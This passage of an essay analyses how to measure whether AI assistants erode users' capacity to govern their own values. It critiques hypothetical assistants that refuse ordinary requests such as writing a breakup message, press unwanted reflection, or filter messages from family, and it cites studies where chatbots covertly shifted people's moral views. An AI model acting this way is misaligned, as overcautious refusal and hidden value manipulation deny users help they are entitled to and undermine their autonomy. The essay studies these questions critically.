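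The test for value manipulation checks only whether the assistant respects the value a user states. If she cares a great deal about palindromes, for example, the assistant loses points for steering her towards the money. An assistant that had spent the past six months instilling that love of palindromes would still pass. Each test is also a single message. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a later benchmark, likewise scores the assistant's first reply. It also extended 270 conversations by three exchanges, but a language model played the user, and *EUDAIMONIA* notes that this doesn't measure long-term effects on real people. Benchmarks like these help a developer choose between two versions of an assistant because they measure a likely cause of gains and losses in the capacity, but they don't measure anything about the person using it.

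### Asking people why they act

Development researchers ask people about their own motives using the Relative Autonomy Index, which comes from the psychology of motivation. The index measures why people do what they do in some part of life, such as growing a particular crop or spending the household's money. Researchers ask a woman how far she does it because somebody makes her, how far because she wants approval or fears blame, and how far because she thinks it matters. The last motive raises her score and the other two lower it, with outside pressure lowering it the most.

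This improves on counting the decisions a woman makes, because someone who makes every decision in fear of her husband will score low. It would also give Nadia's standard of thinness a low score and her concern for animals a high one. But it measures whether people endorse their motives now, so Elsa, who came to love jazz in a cult, would score near the top.

Surveys about AI use are also difficult to rely on because people may overestimate the benefits of an AI and misjudge how much they depend on it. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study the lasting effects of AI on its users, cites recent work on this problem.

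### Taking the AI away

A more direct way to find out whether people can manage without an assistant is to remove it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, collect evidence of this kind from several professions. They argue that AI advice can weaken a person's skill and her formation of values in one field without affecting the rest of her life.

In an experiment on classifying medical images, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. In finance, professionals reported that the more they relied on AI, the less they knew about their customers' data and how to do their tasks unaided. In education, students who had used AI prompts to review classmates' work wrote shorter and more generic comments once the prompts stopped. Buijsman and colleagues caution that this last result may reflect dependence on the prompts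 rather than the loss of a skill.

They worry more about changes in values than about lost skills. In one experiment, a writing assistant with a hidden slant for or against social media shifted participants' stated opinions. Only 10% of participants detected the slant when it matched their own view, and 30% when it didn't. A lost skill may return with practice, but a person who hasn't noticed her values changing doesn't know there is anything to repair. So they propose that a change of values is a person's own only if she can become aware of it. Researchers could check this fairly easily by asking people to recall what they used to think and comparing their answers with a record of their earlier views.

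Randomised trials provide the clearest evidence about skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave some participants an AI for a series of fraction problems, then took it away for the last three. In their better-controlled trial, with 585 people, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. Among the AI users, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this second comparison was not randomised.

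Liu and colleagues also recorded how often people skipped a problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping indicates that someone didn't want to try. It therefore measures whether people exercise their ability, not how much they have. In the first trial, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the other participants skipped 11%. However, that trial excluded weak participants in a flawed way, and in the second trial the overall difference was small enough to be due to chance.

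*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 improved performance in maths practice by 48% but lowered results in an unassisted exam by 17%.

Nadia's skill with fractions is only distantly related to her values. She could forget how to divide them and still run her own life. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about people with satellite navigation, who lose nothing important by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Losing a skill matters when she needs it to decide what to believe or care about.

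In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied a skill of that kind. In three sessions over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake. In each session they judged some items alone, judged them again after discussing them with an AI, and then judged new ones alone. The discussions raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

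This looks like a loss of judgement, but accuracy measured at the start of each session, before any contact with the AI, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. The larger drop may partly be due to tiredness, or to a reliance on the AI that wears off between sessions. Everyone in the study used the AI, so nobody knows how a group without it would have done.

### When a changed mind is no loss

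Experiments on persuasion also follow people over time, and their results are more dramatic. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss them with chatbots. One chatbot had secret instructions to push each rating towards the other side of the scale. Where it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

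Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, even without any influence, but Teng and colleagues say that further analysis ruled this out as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, because people can notice that someone is trying to influence them and still like that person.

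Other effects fade sooner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI's effect on people's attitudes shrank from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 at a later check, while the effect of human persuaders shrank from 7.3 points to 0.4. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think through a dilemma without recommending anything or advocating any values. Compared with people who had only read a fixed text by an AI, those who had talked to the chatbots still gave somewhat more weight afterwards to personal aims, such as their own success, relative to their obligations to others. The difference had almost vanished by the next task.

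How long a change lasts doesn't show whether it was harmful. Nadia's winter of philosophy might affect her for life, while the effect of a trick might be gone by morning. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a study that gave its final test two weeks after the AI conversations to distinguish views people had really adopted from brief compliance, but people can also adopt views through indoctrination.

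Finding out what changed people's minds is more informative. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories under various restrictions. When it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it reduced their belief by about 7 points less than the unrestricted version did. Warning people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Those who changed their minds seem mostly to have done so because of the evidence, as a person with a working capacity for judgement should. So a large change of belief may indicate that the capacity is intact. To confirm this, researchers would also have to give the same people bad evidence and see whether they believed it too.

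### A test of the capacity itself

To test whether using a particular assistant for a year leaves people better or worse at governing their values and beliefs, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use it or to join a comparison group that doesn't. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides a precedent, with 1,400 adults in four groups. People in three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, depending on the group. The fourth group was given no AI and no other task between the first and last surveys. In the year-long test, the comparison group should spend the same amount of time with books or human tutors, so that any difference comes from the assistant and not from thinking about one's life for an hour a week.

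Before using the assistant, each volunteer states her view on a hundred questions of fact and value and says what would make her reconsider each one. Nadia might say that she would give up her standard of thinness if it were damaging her health. The researchers can then use that answer instead of relying on an outlook that the assistant may have given her.

They then test her on twenty of the questions at the start, and on another twenty every three months. For ten of them she reads true and relevant counter-evidence of the kind she said would count. For the other ten she reads something equally vivid that gives her no good reason to change, such as a film star's opinion. The material has to be new to her, or she could repeat an answer that the assistant had already supplied. Her score is

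$$D = P(\text{revises} \mid \text{good reason}) - P(\text{revises} \mid \text{poor reason})$$

where becoming less sure counts as revising.

| Nadia | Revises for good reasons | Revises for poor reasons | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.5 |
| A year later, with new values but the same judgement | 6 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.5 |
| A year later, closed to argument | 2 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
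| A year later, easily led | 8 in 10 | 7 in 10 | 0.1 |

A person's score, $D$, does not fall just because her values change, so good philosophy lessons would leave it unchanged or raise it. It falls if she stops listening to reasons or starts accepting anything. The assistant's effect is the average change in $D$ in the assistant group minus the average change in the comparison group.

In each later round, everyone should go two weeks without AI, answering half the questions on the first day and half on the last. The study by Rani and colleagues suggests that the two days could give different results, and only a loss that remains on the last day would count as a loss of capacity. In some rounds the researchers would ask Nadia to consider the material carefully, to test what she is able to do. In others they would leave it among her ordinary reading to see whether she takes it up without being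 asked. A few questions should be about the assistant, such as whether its advice was sound, because she might judge well about everything except the assistant.

Questions of fact would be fairly easy to score. Values are harder, because Nadia may reasonably change her mind during the year about what counts as a reason, and somebody would then have to decide whether her new standard is sensible or a product of the assistant. Judges who have had no contact with the assistant could do this, but they would rely on their own sense of good reflection, which would make the scoring circular in the same way as the definition. Dropouts are also a problem, since 28 of the 105 people who joined Rani's study left before the end. The people most dependent on an assistant are the most likely to refuse two weeks without it, so refusals should count as a result.

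The test would also be too noisy to score one person. With ten questions of each kind, chance alone would typically move Nadia's $D$ by about 0.26 between rounds, half her starting score. Averaging over a group reduces this noise, and about 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall of 0.05 if the assistant affected everyone about equally. Developers could therefore use such a test to compare two assistants before releasing either, but an assistant couldn't use it to find out how it was affecting Nadia.

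## Would it make an assistant paternalistic?

If a developer solved the measurement problems and trained an assistant to raise people's capacity to govern their own values, Nadia might struggle to get it to do her a simple favour. Political philosophers have argued for decades over a similar worry about freedom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the two kinds of liberty with a driver turning left and then right through an empty town. She is racing to buy cigarettes before the shop closes, although she longs to quit and will probably miss a train to an appointment she cares about. She has negative liberty, because nobody is forcing her to turn or stopping her from going where she likes, but she lacks positive liberty, which is control over her own life. Ordinary empowerment resembles negative liberty, since it counts the roads open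 to her regardless of which one she wants to take. The extension adds something much closer to positive liberty.

### Berlin's warning

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) argues that positive liberty, the idea of freedom as self-mastery, has a dangerous history. People who think of freedom this way divide the self into a rational part that should be in charge and a mass of impulses that should obey. Someone else may then claim to know what a person's rational part wants better than she does, and if he forces her to do it, he can say that he is freeing her. In the worst versions, the "real" self is a church, a state or a race, and its spokesmen feel entitled to bully and torture people in the name of the victims' own freedom.

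Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes right. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if she were different as what she actually chooses. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* illustrates the distinction with fluoride in drinking water. A government that adds fluoride without asking overrides people for the sake of their teeth, and can admit it. It would be much worse to tell them that their rational selves had chosen the fluoride and that drinking it made them freer.

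An assistant that uses a single score for empowerment could act paternalistically. Suppose Nadia has four places she can go on Sundays, which gives her 2 bits of power over her destination. The assistant gets the cinema bus cancelled because she thinks more clearly when she sees fewer films. With three destinations left, she has 1.58 bits, a loss of 0.42. But if her reflection on three separate questions now works 19 times in 20 instead of 9 times in 10, she gains about 0.18 bits on each question, or 0.55 in total. Her combined score rises by 0.13 bits, so the assistant counts this as empowering her even though it has taken away something she wanted. Keeping the two scores separate would at least show the loss.

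Berlin's claim was historical rather than logical, since he allowed that people could misuse negative liberty in the same way, by redefining the self that nobody may interfere with. He later called positive liberty "a valid universal goal" (quoted by The Open University). So his warning doesn't refute the extension, but it does show that the dangerous step is going from what Nadia says she wants to what a better Nadia would want.

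### How an assistant could take that step

An assistant rewarded only for people's capacity might press reflection on those who don't want it. Rewarding the capacity rather than its use removes the most direct reason to pester Nadia, but an indirect reason remains because practice builds the capacity. Berlin noticed that the philosopher John Stuart Mill ran together two ideals, that others should leave people alone and that people should become critical, original and independent. The assistant would pursue Mill's ideal character at the expense of leaving people alone.

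An assistant that maximised people's capacity might also refuse work they choose to hand over, since doing it themselves would be better practice. It would make no allowance for deference that Sharma and colleagues consider acceptable. They see deferring as a problem only when it distorts someone's beliefs, judgements or actions, so they don't automatically treat it as disempowering when children defer to their parents or adults choose relationships in which they give up authority.

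An assistant that tested whether people revise their views for good reasons would treat religious and traditional commitments as defects. Nadia's grandmother has kept her church's fasts since childhood and says nothing could make her stop. She would score zero on this question, so the assistant would see her fasting as a promising place to intervene.

Finally, the assistant might try to protect people from one another's influence. Her priest and daughters influence her through affection and example at least as much as through argument. If the assistant predicted that their influence would lower her score, it would have a reason to filter their messages or fill her diary with other things. That would probably backfire, since people work out what they value partly by talking to those close to them, but an assistant with a crude model of reflection wouldn't predict this.

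### A message ending a relationship

Nadia asks her assistant to write a message ending her two-year relationship with Marek. She wants four sentences, kind but final, ready to send.

Requests like this are common among the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged. The assistant wrote out greetings, replies and breakup messages word for word, sometimes with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Some users asked what to say next more than a hundred times in one conversation, and some said they couldn't think for themselves.

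Nadia first scored 0.5 on the test of how well she responds to reasons. Suppose the assistant predicts that an hour of talking through the breakup would raise her score by 0.002, and that writing the message for her would lower it by 0.0005 because she would lose a little practice at saying what she means. No test could detect changes this small in one person, so the assistant would have to rely on its own forecast.

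An assistant that maximises her capacity proposes the hour of conversation instead of writing the message. It would do the same if the hour did a hundred times less good, because its score counts only her capacity. It ignores the three months she has already spent deciding and Marek's wish to know where he stands.

An assistant that only avoids reducing Nadia's capacity has no reason to start that conversation. Taken strictly, though, the rule also forbids writing the message, since that would reduce her capacity by 0.0005. Its designer could allow losses of up to 0.001 at a time, but then 400 difficult messages over the years would reduce her capacity by 0.2, with each one allowed. The rule also locks in gains. If a winter of studying philosophy raised her capacity to 0.6, the assistant would have to keep it there, even though nobody saw anything wrong with 0.5.

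If the assistant only has to keep her score above a minimum of 0.3, it writes the message, and could write 400 of them before her score reached the minimum. The problem is that when someone starts below the minimum, at 0.25 for example, the assistant behaves like the maximiser until she reaches 0.3. It therefore turns away the users who find such messages hardest to write.

An assistant that follows her stated wishes writes the message too. It would also do so if she were drunk, or if a jealous friend had lied to talk her into the breakup. Her ratings probably wouldn't correct this behavior, since users tend to approve of conversations that could disempower them.

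| The assistant's rule | She has thought about it for three months | She is drunk at two in the morning | She has already had 400 difficult messages written for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise her capacity | Proposes a long talk instead | Proposes a long talk instead | Proposes a long talk instead |
| Never reduce it | Won't write it | Won't write it | Won't write it |
| Keep it above a minimum | Writes it | Writes it, or waits until morning if the minimum applies to her state that night | Won't write it |
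| Follow her stated wishes | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it |

Keeping a minimum comes closest to what a good friend would do, provided the minimum covers Nadia's state that night as well as her general capacity. The approach also needs to change for cases where long reliance brings her near that minimum. The assistant should then write the message and mention that she hasn't written one herself since the spring, so she can decide whether that bothers her.

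### A minimum of what?

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, work out a more careful kind of minimum. They build on Nussbaum's list of capabilities and the related work of the economist Amartya Sen. Let $Q$ be the ways of living open to Nadia before she deals with an AI system, and $Q'$ the ways open to her afterwards. $Q'^{*}$ contains those in $Q'$ that keep her above a minimum on every capability on the list. $M(Q,v)$ contains the lives in $Q$ that no other life open to her beats, judged by her own considered values $v$. If she had at least one life above every minimum to begin with, the system must meet two conditions:

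$$Q'^{*} \neq \varnothing$$

$$\text{for every } b \text{ in } M(Q,v) \text{ there is a } b' \text{ in } Q' \text{ with } v(b') \succeq v(b)$$

So the system must leave at least one life open to her that is above every minimum. It must also leave her something at least as good, by her own values, as each of the best lives open to her before. Improving her position further is assistance, which is admirable but not required for the system to deal with her.

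The minimum applies to the lives Nadia could lead, and she may choose to live below it. London and Heidari give the example of someone who works longer hours than she has to because she finds the job fulfilling. Nadia's grandmother could likewise keep fasting without questioning it, as long as she remained able to question it.

The second condition would restrain the maximiser. If quiet evenings are part of the life Nadia most wants, an assistant that fills them with searching questions takes that life away. Improving her judgement can't make up for this, because $v$ gives a separate rating for each of her goals and the new life must do at least as well on all of them. For the same reason, the assistant couldn't trade the cinema bus for clearer thinking if the cinema is one of her goals.

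But London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. Their conditions therefore can't account for an assistant that alters $v$ itself, which is the problem the extension was meant to solve. A designer could use the conditions to help restrain a protective assistant, but would still need something else to stop a manipulative one.

### Values formed under oppression

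An assistant also needs to know whose capacity is intact, and philosophers disagree about whether that depends on what people value. Content-neutral accounts, such as Christman's, hold that it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberty illustrates his view with a Muslim woman who follows her family's fundamentalist doctrines. She lacks positive liberty if her community indoctrinated or deceived her. She has it if she knew of other reasonable options, could really have taken them, and weighed them. On this view, forcing her to live differently can't make her freer in either case, so it gives no support to what Berlin feared, coercing people in the name of their own freedom.

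The drawback is that some values formed under oppression may count as autonomous under a content-neutral account. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves cities for his job, counting her own friendships as unimportant. Suppose she has considered other lives and approves of this one. She may then count as autonomous under a content-neutral account, even if she learned as a girl that her wishes don't matter. Substantive accounts can avoid this result because they limit what an autonomous person can value. But an assistant that used one would have to judge the values of millions of users.

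Much of this debate concerns adaptive preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes them as preferences that people unconsciously fit to oppressive conditions. The social theorist Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster objected that the change happens without the fox's awareness. He thought better of people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

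Berlin faced a version of this problem. According to the Mises Institute, he first described liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires, then saw that, by that definition, a ruler could increase liberty by conditioning people to want less. Ordinary empowerment avoids this mistake because the grapes are out of reach whatever the fox thinks of them. The extended measure can't avoid the problem as easily because it requires assessing how the fox formed his opinion.

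Nussbaum argues that habit, fear and low expectations can shape what people want. Some of the women she discusses accept lower wages than men without complaint. This is one reason she wants governments to secure her list of capabilities instead of just satisfying people's existing preferences. The list is a substantive view about what people need.

Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, defines adaptive preferences as deprived people's preferences that perpetuate their deprivation. On this definition, the preferences are bad for the people who hold them but don't necessarily show that anything is wrong with how those people think. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* says that Khader rejects the view that adaptive preferences are failures of autonomy. The reviewer discusses a woman who risks HIV because the alternative is starvation or assault.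 She may see clearly that she is choosing the lesser evil. Khader also warns outsiders against "confusing difference with deprivation", or failing to see that an unfamiliar way of life may be a good one. She proposes that outsiders work with the people concerned to identify what keeps them from a flourishing life consistent with their own cultural values.

Khader's later article, *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), argues against accounts on which autonomy partly consists in living under social conditions that meet some moral standard. Oppressive conditions don't meet it, so oppressed people lack autonomy by definition. If respect for autonomy also restrains paternalism, then people who are already under others' control lose their protection against further control.

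An essay in The Philosopher shows how this can go wrong in programmes to stop girls leaving school early. Planners who ignore the girls' own views may miss that the real issue is violence at school, or that marriage offers more security than an education. They may then do harm by denying small loans to girls who have left. An assistant could make the same mistake if a sixteen-year-old girl asked for help with a loan application for a sewing business. If it treated her decision to leave school as a symptom, it might steer her back to a classroom where the teacher beats her.

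Even content-neutral accounts aren't neutral about everything. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, points out that Sen declines to say which capabilities people should value, but takes reflective scrutiny to be valuable without scrutinising it in the same way. An assistant that builds reflective capacity likewise favours one view of how to live. That commitment is modest if the assistant only keeps reflection available to people, but considerable if it maximises their ability to reflect.

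An assistant that takes a content-neutral view of autonomy might wrongly accept the deferential wife's values. This seems less dangerous than wrongly rejecting them, which would make the assistant one more authority that discounts what she says. An assistant that accepts her values can still tell her about jobs, legal advice and old friends who would like to hear from her.

### When a choice isn't fully voluntary

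The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives Mill's example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge when nobody present speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft position. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he thought the law could have good reason to prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is less than "substantially voluntary", but never when it is voluntary. This seems about right for Nadia's message. If she is ending things because Marek missed her birthday, and the assistant can see an unread email saying that his train broke down, it should tell her. If she still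 wants the message, the assistant should write it.

However, how much interference soft paternalism allows depends on its test of voluntariness. Feinberg's word "substantially" sets a threshold that most adults meet most of the time. A score for reflective capacity has no such threshold, and almost everyone could reflect better than they do. If an assistant treated every shortfall as a defect in voluntariness, it could overrule almost anyone and still call itself a soft paternalist.

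London and Heidari set stricter tests. They adapt a case in which a woman absorbed in conversation steps onto a downtown train, and her friend, who knows she is going uptown, drags her off. This is justified because the friend knows what she would choose by her own values, she is missing a fact that would change her mind, there is no time to tell her, and the tug on her arm harms her less than taking the wrong train would. Stopping the whole train would be disproportionate.

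An assistant that communicates in words will rarely pass the test about time, because it can nearly always tell Nadia the fact. So it would usually be unjustified to protect her from a mistake by refusing to write her message. If she has been drinking, refusing may be justified, because she may not be able to take the information in. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be rare, and they warn that a helper will often be wrong about what a person values.

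They also describe domination, in which one party has so much control over another's information or circumstances that she does what he wants regardless of her own values. They count unjustified paternalism as a kind of domination. So good intentions wouldn't excuse an assistant that arranged all of Nadia's reading to make her more reflective than she wished to be.

### Binding one's future self

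People sometimes ask others to overrule them. London and Heidari mention software that someone installs before going out drinking, which blocks her messages unless she can solve fairly simple maths problems. An older person might have an AI cut off scam calls, or stop him buying gift cards after a suspicious text. London and Heidari think such systems are permissible because the person sets them up himself to guard against a specific problem he foresees, with limits on how long they last and how much they restrict him.

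Berlin's objection doesn't apply here, because the actual Nadia gave the instruction, not an imagined better version of her. But she may later want to withdraw it. Suppose that after the breakup she tells the assistant not to help her write to Marek for a month, whatever she says, and in the second week she asks it to. An assistant that follows her stated wishes now has two that conflict. An assistant that scores her capacity week by week may count the ban as a loss, because the ban makes it harder for her to act on a change of mind.

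That would be a mistake in many cases. In *Towards a Liberal Behavioural Political Economy*, Dold and Lewis recount the economist James Buchanan's example of a repentant smoker who forbids himself to smoke. He restricts his choices in order to change what he wants, and if he keeps the rule for long enough, his preferences shift and he becomes the non-smoker he had imagined.

Some commitments bind people too tightly. Mill thought people shouldn't be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism explains his argument as limiting someone's autonomy now to preserve it later. Elsa might ask her assistant never again to show her anything critical of the jazz cult. By Mill's reasoning, the assistant should refuse to make that permanent, even though she seems to be asking freely.

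A delay handles many of the cases in between without requiring the assistant to decide which of Nadia's preferences is the real one. The assistant could agree that Nadia can cancel her ban at any time, but that the cancellation takes effect two days later. If she cancels on Saturday night because she is drunk or lonely, she will probably feel differently by Monday, and if she has really reconsidered, she only has to wait two days.

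### Offers she can decline

A defender of the extension can reply that an assistant can build someone's capacity without overruling her, by offering to help her reflect and respecting a refusal. Dold and Lewis defend a similar approach to public policy, developing the work of the economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap. Experiments suggest that people often have no settled preference until they have to choose, so there may be no true preference for a government to serve. Hargreaves Heap concludes that policy should attend to the conditions in which people form preferences, and leave it to them which preferences they form.

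Dold and Lewis list abilities that people need for this, including imagining a different character for themselves, noticing how other people shape their wants, and sticking with a new preference until it takes hold. Some of the help they describe is ordinary. For example, someone assessing an applicant's score on an unfamiliar test will judge it better if she knows the average, and someone who hates washing up can learn to save a favourite podcast for it. At a larger scale, they favour education, a lively arts scene, public debate and a basic income that gives people time to think.

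They admit that many people are happy to follow fashions and norms, and may find all this "too psychologically demanding". That is no great problem if people can decline, but declining is harder when the offer comes from an assistant rewarded for improving them. The assistant could learn that Nadia says yes on lonely Sunday evenings and make its offers then. Her freedom to refuse therefore has to be a rule that the reward can't override. For instance, the assistant might offer once, drop the subject if she isn't interested, and get no reward whether or not she accepts.

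Even if the assistant only made polite offers of help, it would have to keep assessing how well Nadia thinks to know what to offer, and she might reasonably prefer an assistant that didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberty describes liberals who think that respecting people means viewing them from the outside and taking their choices at face value, so they may deliberately ignore what goes on inside a person.

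### Limiting only the assistant's own influence

A more modest rule would forbid the assistant from weakening Nadia's capacity, but give it no duty to improve her or protect her from anyone else. This answers most of the objection. The assistant would have no reason to question the grandmother's fasts, turn away her priest or press anyone to reflect. It also wouldn't need a theory of what people would want if they were wiser.

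The rule could still lead the assistant to refuse requests, though. When Nadia hands over her difficult messages, any loss of skill comes from the assistant's own help, so a strict version of the rule would forbid the assistant to write her breakup message. To prevent this, the designer would have to allow losses that she knowingly accepts, but forbid the assistant to encourage them.

The rule leaves people unprotected from influence by anyone other than the assistant. Cannell expected a powerful AI to have better things to do than change people's minds, but changing minds is a cult recruiter's aim. Under this rule, the assistant could book Elsa's train to the cult's retreat and summarise the leader's letters for her. An accurate summary might manipulate her almost as effectively as the letters themselves, and it is unclear whether that would count as the assistant's influence or the leader's.

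Small effects can also add up across products. If Nadia used ten AI services and each stayed within a limit of 0.02, together they could lower her score from 0.5 to 0.3.

Elsa could regain some protection by asking for it, as people do with scam filters. But the people who most need protection are the least likely to ask for it, and Elsa doesn't see anything she needs to be protected from.

For adults this still seems an acceptable drawback. Elsa's friends, her doctor and in extreme cases a court can step in, and each of them knows something about her and has to answer for the decision. An assistant with a mistaken idea of good thinking would apply it in millions of homes at once. But a child born into the cult has never had a chance to ask for anything, and everyone she knows belongs to it. Some liberals who would leave adults alone would still educate children to have open minds, while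 others say that such decisions belong to the parents. A rule that the assistant may attend only to its own influence in effect leaves the decision to the parents.
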